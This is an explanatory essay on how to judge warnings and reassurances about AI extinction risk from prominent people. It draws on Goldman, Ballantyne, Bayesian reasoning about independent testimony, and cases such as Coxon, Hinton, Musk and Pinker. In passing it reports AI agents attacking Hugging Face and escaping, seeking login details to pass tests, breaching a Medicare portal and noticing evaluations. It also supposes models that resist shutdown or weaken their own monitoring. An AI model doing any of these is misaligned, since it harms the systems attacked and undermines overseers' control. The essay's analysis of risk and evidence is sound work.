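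Almost any criminal could afford that price, but the test was easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also expects openly downloadable models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, to match the Astra models during 2027.

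Biological weapons are the more frightening case, because a disease can spread far beyond its first victims. Researchers study uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with only the internet and a library. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 leading systems in fields including biology and chemistry, and found that they were improving extraordinarily fast. OpenAI raised its own rating for these dangers in 2025, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 could probably give a novice meaningful help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

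None of this measures how much more likely an attack has become. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model that answers questions well removes only some of those obstacles. Even an attack that killed 50 to 100 million people, as the 1918 flu did, would fall far short of what the forecasting panels call a catastrophe. The evidence for serious harm in the near future is therefore strongest for misuse, but the idea that misuse could cause extinction is as speculative as the idea that misaligned goals could.

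### Deciding before the evidence is complete

AISI's leaders told the prime minister in a letter that there is no reliable evidence that existing safety measures would control more powerful systems. They think AI could speed up its own development considerably in 2027. They admit that they don't know when or by how much, that shortages of chips or data could slow progress, and that many of their figures come from AI companies.

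The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 other experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. The report leaves the choice of policy to governments.

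Governments can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance which findings would lead to which restrictions. A government could, for example, require a company to stop using a model internally if independent testers find that it resists being switched off. People who disagree about how likely that finding is could still agree on how to respond to it.

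## How to weigh warnings and reassurances from prominent people

Few people read incident reports or monitoring studies, and most hear about AI risk from someone well known. For example, a Nobel laureate says 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction, a researcher resigns in protest, or a famous psychologist calls the scenarios preposterous. Listeners usually can't check such claims, so they have to decide how much to trust the speaker.

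### Judging experts from outside

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- arguments: the case each expert makes, and how well it answers the other's;
- agreement: how many other experts take the same side;
- credentials: what people qualified to judge experts think of these two, as shown by degrees, jobs and so on;
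- interests: whether either expert gains if people believe them;
- track record: how often each was right before.

A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, but can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a modest sign that the first side knows more. He warns that a practised debater can give the same impression just by being quick and fluent.

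To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Even if nobody lies, money can affect which questions people ask and how they interpret ambiguous results. A whole field can also share a bias, for example if its members habitually overstate their findings to win funding.

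Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Many people have a track record like this on AI's capabilities, because many of their predictions have come due, but nobody has one on extinction.

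*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic, and doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts conflict. That may be true of a question as big as whether AI will kill everyone, but the tests work on smaller claims, as the cases below show.

Credentials are the easiest of the five to misuse, because they apply to only one subject. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack expertise. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that the doses didn't work. Ballantyne argues that an expert needs both a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it, and that skills often don't carry over to other fields.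 He describes Brazilian children who did arithmetic correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street, but couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school.

Ballantyne calls questions that need evidence from several fields "hybridized questions". For example, explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in one field might defend a confident answer by saying that evidence from the other fields is irrelevant, that one field's evidence is conclusive, or that skills from one field are enough for the rest. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. He advises experts to learn the other field, work with somebody from it, or be less confident.

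AI risk is a hybridized question, and it isn't obvious who is trespassing on whom. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If AI safety researchers define them, nearly every outside critic is a trespasser, but if psychologists and historians do, most AI safety researchers are trespassers too. It is more useful to ask whether a speaker has the evidence for a particular claim than whether they belong in the debate. Ballantyne's argument is mainly about experts who realise that they are trespassing. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) points out that a good account should also cover those who don't admit it, and on AI these are often the most confident speakers.

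### Five voices or one?

Agreement between prominent people is stronger evidence if each reached the conclusion independently. News reports often present their agreement as if they had.

Suppose you think a claim has a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. Five people then tell you it is true. Each is three times as likely to say so if the claim is true as if it is false, so each one triples the odds. If all five worked it out independently, the factors multiply:

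3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds become 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%. But if four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, the odds only triple, to 3 to 99, or about 3%.

Goldman proves the general point. Suppose X has said that a claim is true, and then Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by:

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

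A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The factor is still 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y adds evidence only by being more likely to disagree when X is wrong, perhaps because Y has separate data or has tested X's reasons.

Most real cases fall in between. If each of the four later speakers did a little checking of their own and multiplies the odds by 1.2, the total factor is 3 × 1.2⁴, or about 6.2. This raises the 1% to about 6%, which is much closer to the result for one speaker than for five independent ones.

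On 9 September 2026, for example, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was "not unreasonable". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented this as support for Hubinger, who had just put the risk above 10%. But Ball reports that Hinton was giving his opinion of Hubinger's estimate, so his comment isn't a second measurement of the risk. It still adds some support, because Hinton had given similar figures before and knows enough about neural networks to recognise a bad argument about them.

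Reassurances can share a source too. If five columnists say that AI progress has stalled, and all of them are relying on LeCun, their columns count as one opinion.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he had spent three years on pretraining research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined because of its reputation for safety. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he claimed that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might wipe everyone out before the decade ends.

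According to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote in the rest of the thread that many people at OpenAI haven't taken the risk to heart. He said people at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. He thought the American companies could agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

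Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Coxon and Hubinger made several claims at once, and their jobs tell them much more about some of these than about others.

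| Claim | What their position tells them |
|---|---|
| People who build AI are sincerely afraid of it | A great deal, because they are among those people and hear what colleagues say in private |
| Progress isn't slowing | A great deal, because they see training results before anyone outside does |
| Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence | A great deal, because Hubinger would help to write one |
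| Competition makes companies cut corners | Something about the pressure, but Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic do it |
| AI has a chance above 10% of killing everyone within a decade | How well present safety methods work, but little about weapons, governments or models that don't exist yet |

Outsiders have since been able to check some of this. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, said that progress wasn't slowing, and two months later OpenAI's loss record showed that pretraining had sped up. Coxon also said that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, and AISI later found the same in a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Like Goldman's eclipse on a smaller scale, these were insider claims that the public could check only later.

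The claim about cutting corners is weaker. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Coxon as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". But Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. His statement is a plausible prediction about incentives, not a report of misconduct.

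The 10% estimate is even weaker evidence. Three colleagues who confirm that people at Anthropic are afraid each add evidence, because each is reporting his own feelings. But when they say that extinction is a serious possibility, they are drawing on much the same data, reading and conversations, and they chose to work at a company whose founders already believed it. Their opinions about extinction should therefore count as closer to one independent opinion than to three.

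### Was it marketing?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people thought Hubinger's post was either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and describing its product as dangerous also implies that the product is powerful.

It is hard to accuse Coxon of this. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Free Press Journal reports that he left after four. He did keep shares in OpenAI, but he was also criticizing OpenAI and asking for a slowdown that could reduce the value of those shares. Attention can be a reward too, and outsiders can't tell how much it mattered to him. His assurance that this was "not a marketing stunt" doesn't help, since he would probably say the same if it were one.

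We can test the suspicion about Hubinger by asking how likely his post would be under each explanation. A company trying to impress investors is much less likely to have its head of alignment science announce that it has no plan for controlling what it is building than to say that its next model will transform the economy. The political response was also bad for business. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill with prison sentences of 20 years for people who work on superintelligence. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, Hubinger was already publishing research on how AI could acquire unintended goals. Marketing therefore seems a poor explanation of what he believes.

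Financial interest better explains other things that AI companies publicise. Interests matter most when a claim serves the financial interests of those making it, as in Goldman's drug studies. A company gains if people believe that its next model will be astonishing or that its products are safe, so those claims deserve more scepticism than the statement "We have no plan", which still deserves some.

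A few days after the resignation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. According to Noahpinion, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, formerly the head of DeepMind, quickly agreed. Supporting a slowdown that would also bind rivals requires little sacrifice, so these statements are weaker evidence of worry than a slowdown by any one of the four would be.

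### Why 110 million views are not evidence

The number of views a warning gets doesn't measure the credibility of the person who gave it. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days. Jan Leike, who was much more senior and had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, got 6.1 million when he resigned with a very similar message in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma got about one million in two days when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

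Lichtenberg, who collected most of these figures, offers an explanation from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In what they call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they then repeat it, so others hear it more often. This can happen without any change in the evidence for the claim.

An information cascade is similar, but the people in it are behaving sensibly. Suppose a warning is false, and each person has a private hunch about it that is right 60% of the time. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two people both guess wrong and say the warning is true. Even if the third person's hunch is that it's false, that is one hunch against two, so the third person agrees with them. Everyone after that faces the same choice and does the same, so a thousand people can end up agreeing because the first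 two guessed wrong.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't count against him either. His reach mostly reflects the timing. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on the day he resigned, its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and surveys found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. The Navier–Stokes result and the attack are evidence about AI, but for anyone who has already taken them into account, treating the post's reach as further evidence would count them twice.

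A widely seen warning can change the risk, though, by changing what governments do. Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because politicians had started to take AI seriously. By the same reasoning, a warning that 110 million people see could be a reason to think disaster slightly less likely.

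### Hawking and Musk

The most famous warnings about AI before ChatGPT came from people who didn't do AI research. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that AI could redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution would hold people back. This is essentially I. J. Good's argument from 1965. Hawking gave no date or probability, so his warning was not a forecast.

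Ball complains that people treated Hawking's prophecies with "guru-like gravitas", and he is right that a record in cosmology doesn't qualify someone to predict AI. But Hawking had followed Ballantyne's recommendation earlier in 2014, when he wrote a newspaper article on the subject with three other scientists, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. A listener could reasonably have treated Hawking's warning as a reason to look up Russell's arguments and judge them without regard to Hawking's fame.

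Elon Musk's warnings of the same year drew on Nick Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*. In August 2014 he recommended it in a post that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." His endorsement gave people who had already read the book no new evidence about whether it was right. That November, in a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared, Musk wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, nothing had happened that most people would describe that way, although the phrase is vague enough to argue about.

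Musk's later predictions are easier to score. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, which didn't happen. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or within two years. By April 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which was impressive but well short of what he predicted. Musk has repeatedly been right that a technology would improve but wrong by years about when, including in his 2015 forecast of fully self-driving cars.

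Musk's interests are also unusually conflicted. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful models for six months, and he incorporated his own AI company the same month. The letter may have been sincere, but a pause would also have given his company time to catch up. Axios reports that Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%. Given his record of predicting dates and the lack of published reasoning behind the number, it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

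### What a signature shows

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, the Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

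A signature shows that somebody supports a policy but not how likely they think extinction is, so the number of signatures isn't an estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign, since even some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought 1% was high. Someone who expects no catastrophe but worries about jobs or civil liberties could also sign, because the statement's introduction mentions those too.

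Prince Harry's opinion counts as much as anyone's on whether the public wants superintelligence, and the agreement between Bannon and Rice is informative. But only a few of the statement's signatories have relevant knowledge about whether anyone can build it safely. Their reasons are public, and reading them is more useful than counting the other signatories.

A July 2026 letter had fewer famous signatories but more relevant ones. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Many of them had seen unreleased models, and a slowdown could cost them money, so the letter is good evidence that concern inside the companies is widespread and sincere. But the signatures are not 1,100 separate assessments, because everyone signed the same text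 just after learning of the same escape by OpenAI's agents.

### A science writer's objection

Philip Ball thinks the public has been far too deferential to AI companies. He notes that a junior researcher set off the panic and hardly anyone asked where the claims came from, because people assumed that the technology's makers must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

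That is a fair criticism, and much the same one that Goldman and Ballantyne would make. But Ball also says that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everybody else, which doesn't fit the history. Good published his argument in 1965, people were debating the danger on online forums in the 1990s, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's book, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. AI companies didn't invent the idea, though they may have spread it and profited from it.

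The claim's origin also wouldn't settle whether it's true. A science writer is well placed to investigate how a claim spread and who gained from it. But to show that this one is wrong, Ball would also have to address the evidence for it, including the summer's attacks by AI agents, which embarrassed the companies that had to disclose them.

### Pinker and Alexander

The most prominent argument of autumn 2026 was between two people who work outside AI. On 20 September Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI risk. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he calls such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He would prefer bets on verifiable predictions. Goldman's warning about fluent debaters supports his objection to debates.

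In the letter Pinker stands by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His main example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. But according to a Chinese summary by IT之家, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He also concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them.

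The concession matters because Pinker and Alexander differ most in their track records, and Alexander's has earned him more trust on how capable AI will become. In 2022 they took part in a long argument about whether bigger models would be smarter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. At the time, models couldn't reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such mistakes, and they did. He also quotes Pinker doubting in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially". Alexander picked these examples himself, but the selection doesn't matter much because Pinker admits the general error.

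A better record of forecasting capabilities doesn't show that someone is right about the danger. The tournament's AI experts also forecast capabilities better than the superforecasters, and that didn't show who was right about extinction. Pinker's own field is more relevant. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says the discussion is "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI and the history of technology. In Ballantyne's terms, he is accusing the other side of trespassing. A psychologist can say with authority that people's desire to dominate is a product of evolution and doesn't automatically come with intelligence.

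Instrumental convergence, the theory that worries Alexander, requires only a goal that more resources would help to reach, not a desire to dominate. Commenters on the Alignment Forum's copy of the 2022 debate, many of them admirers of Pinker's books, were dismayed that he had argued about AI for years without seeming to know this idea. In a later example, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face sought login details to help them pass a test, with no sign of wanting to rule anybody. Pinker's point about dominance doesn't settle whether AI will have goals open-ended enough to threaten everyone, which is still unclear.

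In November, Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with the deadly ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which drones hunt down the last survivors. The passage does sound absurd when quoted on its own, but one far-fetched story doesn't show that every route to disaster is far-fetched.

Pinker's argument about numbers is stronger. He points out that Alexander has put the risk of extinction at one in five and at one in three without giving dates. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes his phrase for such estimates, "moods with decimal points". The phrase is harsh, but it describes a p(doom) with no date and no reasoning well. Pinker's own word, "preposterous", also expresses an attitude, and it gives no number at all. If he means that the risk is below one in a thousand, he could say so,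 and people could then ask how he knows.

Each would also risk his reputation by changing sides, because Pinker dismissed these fears in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and Alexander put his name to *AI 2027*. They disagree less about what to do than their tone suggests. Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it. A reader can therefore consider whether governments should require independent oversight of AI companies without first deciding which man is right.

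### When someone changes their mind

Someone who has said the same thing for 20 years would probably say it again tomorrow whether or not it was true, so hearing it again is weak evidence. A change of mind is more informative because something must have caused it, but how much weight it deserves depends on the cause.

On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced such a change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel isn't a researcher, but he has interviewed many at length, which comes close to following Ballantyne's advice never to trespass alone.

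A major reason Patel changed his dates was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which anyone who follows the news also knows about. If you have already moved your dates because of that progress, moving them again because Patel moved his would count the same evidence twice. His announcement is mainly useful for checking whether you reacted enough. It is also about timing, so by itself it isn't evidence about whether AI will be dangerous. Other well-informed people saw the same results and reached different conclusions. Two weeks after the announcement, Ege Erdil said on Patel's podcast that his median date for full automation was 2040.

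Reports that someone has changed their mind about AI risk can exaggerate the change. Semafor describes Paul Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off gradually and be made safe, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano has strong credentials, having helped to develop the methods that companies use to train models on human feedback. But he wasn't a sceptic before, since in April 2023 he had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He has mostly changed his view of how soon it could happen, which is still worth knowing because he used to expect more time.

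Journalists also have little reason to report that someone's view hasn't changed. When several people change their minds, readers can better judge how much weight to give this if they know how many others looked at the same evidence and kept their view, or changed it in the opposite direction.

### Which field is the relevant one?

No single profession covers all of the claims on which a prediction of extinction depends.

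| Part of the question | Who knows most about it | What they are less able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI become, and when? | Machine-learning researchers, especially those with access to unreleased models; forecasters, for turning evidence into dates | Whether very capable AI would be dangerous |
| What would it try to do? | Researchers who study how training shapes a model's behaviour | How far results from present models apply to stronger ones |
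| Could it break into computers and stay there? | Security specialists | How quickly attackers will improve |
| Could it, or somebody using it, kill people on a vast scale? | Biologists, epidemiologists and weapons specialists | How much help future AI would give |
| Would people stop it in time? | Regulators, historians and political scientists | How much warning they would get |

Experts often apply their knowledge of one question to others it doesn't answer. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal and concludes that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" makes it worse. Knowledge of security can explain how the agent got in and what would have kept it out, but it can't show that future dangers will be mundane too, because that depends on how capable AI becomes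 and what it does with its abilities. Hinton made the opposite mistake with radiology, where he knew what image-reading AI could do but not what radiologists did all day.

A personal p(doom) combines every row, so it is only as reliable as the person's judgment on the row they know least about. Nearly everyone who gives one knows little about at least two of the rows. This is a reason to give more weight to work that brings the fields together, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, than to any contributor's private number.

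### A procedure for the next claim

1. Restate the claim as an event with a date and a probability. If you can't, you have learned how the speaker feels about AI and not much else.
2. Pick out the part that the speaker is in a position to know, and set the rest aside.
3. Ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. Money, reputation and a long-held position can all make the answer yes.
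4. Trace the claim to its source. Count each source once, however many people repeat it, and leave out evidence that you have already taken into account.
5. Look up the speaker's earlier predictions whose dates have passed.
6. Decide how far to change your estimate, and write down what would make you change it back.

Suppose the head of an AI company tells a television interviewer that keeping superintelligence under control is "basically a solved problem". This claim doesn't specify an event or date, but you could restate it as a prediction that independent testers will find no case in 2027 of the company's agents weakening their own monitoring. The speaker has seen private test results, which is a reason to listen to their views on present models, though not on superintelligence. An executive with shares to sell would probably say this whether or not it was true, so the statement is little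 evidence either way. If the company's engineers then agree, they are probably relying on the same tests, so their agreement adds little. Agreement from outside testers with full access and the freedom to publish would be new evidence. If the company said something similar shortly before its last incident, that is a reason to wait for the outside testers' findings.
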